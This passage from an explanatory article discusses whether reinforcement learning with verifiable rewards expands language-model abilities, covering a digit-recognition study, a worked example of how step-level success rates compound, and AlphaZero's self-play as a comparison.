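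Nguyen and colleagues studied the effect in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In pre-training, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The researchers then used GRPO to reward correct guesses. This lowered the share of test images that the pre-trained networks solved within *k* attempts (pass@k), but did not lower it for networks that started from random weights. Training mainly on rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the networks forgot the common ones.

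They conclude that a model relies on features from pre-training, so it improves quickly on easy problems and slowly on hard ones. Training on hard problems expands its abilities most, but too much of it makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. This could reconcile the conflicting results, because on unfamiliar tasks the model has little to forget. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described the wider question as under debate.

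Model size may matter too. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds reasoning ability in models with 7 billion parameters but mostly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion. The evidence is that RLVR's lead over supervised fine-tuning is smaller in the larger models, which could have other causes.

### How small improvements combine

Suppose a model must get twenty steps right in a row to complete a task, and has an independent 50% chance at each step. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts, as with a twenty-tactic proof written without Lean's feedback. Even in 1,024 attempts, its chance of at least one success would be about 0.1%, so the task would appear to be beyond the model in a typical pass@k test. Verdicts on the whole task would be nearly useless for training because they would supply only about one bit per 49,000 attempts.

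Suppose the same steps also appear in short problems with their own verifiers. The pass rate on these problems is 0.5, so each verdict carries a full bit of information. If training raises the success rate on every step to 99%, the model completes the twenty-step task 82% of the time.

The developer can start with shorter tasks instead of isolating single steps. The model would pass five-step tasks about 3% of the time at first, which is enough to begin training. If that training raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would pass the twenty-step task 12% of the time, and training could continue with verdicts on the whole task. Similarly, in Prakash and Buvanesh's work on graph puzzles, training on verdicts for easier puzzles made the hard ones solvable.

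A model that learns to combine steps has learned something new, even if it could already do every step. In the same way, a child who can add and multiply single digits still has to learn long multiplication. Sceptics also compare the trained model with the original one, but training draws its attempts from the current model. Once the model can reliably complete twenty steps, it can use the whole sequence as one step in a longer task.

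The arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that the model already completes each one fairly often. It also assumes that the model can identify the next step, which may be the hardest part of a real problem. If an essential step has a pass rate near zero, training on the other nineteen won't help.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the hardest case for sceptics to explain because it started from random play and used no human games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), summarising the original paper, reports that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess after four hours of training and about 20 million games against itself. After nine hours and about 44 million games, it could beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time.

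A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million training games carry at most 70 million bits, or about 8.7 megabytes. This is 13 times the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but AlphaZero had no pre-training.

AlphaZero's training clearly did more than bring out what the network already did some of the time. If each position has about thirty legal moves and three of them are good enough, a random player would find forty good moves in a row about once in 10<sup>40</sup> games.

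Self-play also kept AlphaZero from getting stuck at a zero pass rate. A language model that can't solve a problem fails every time, but one of two weak chess players can still beat the other. AlphaZero's opponent improved at the same rate as AlphaZero, so the results stayed hard to predict and kept providing information.

The rules gave AlphaZero much more than the final result. They determined the legal moves in every position and the exact consequence of each, so its tree search could explore many continuations before choosing a move. The network learned to predict the moves that the search selected, much as in expert iteration. Each position provided a detailed training target as well as the result of the game. The search computed those detailed targets from the rules and the network's own estimates, without any outside data.

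The trained network also made the search more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

AlphaZero shows that a system can learn a new ability without a large supply of outside data. It is weaker evidence about training a language model with GRPO, which usually has no search, no list of legal moves and only one verdict for a long response. AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero because Lean checks every step, but it still needed human proofs before reinforcement learning could start. Yue and colleagues also contrast RLVR with game-playing programs, and suggest that it may need better ways to explore, or tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results.
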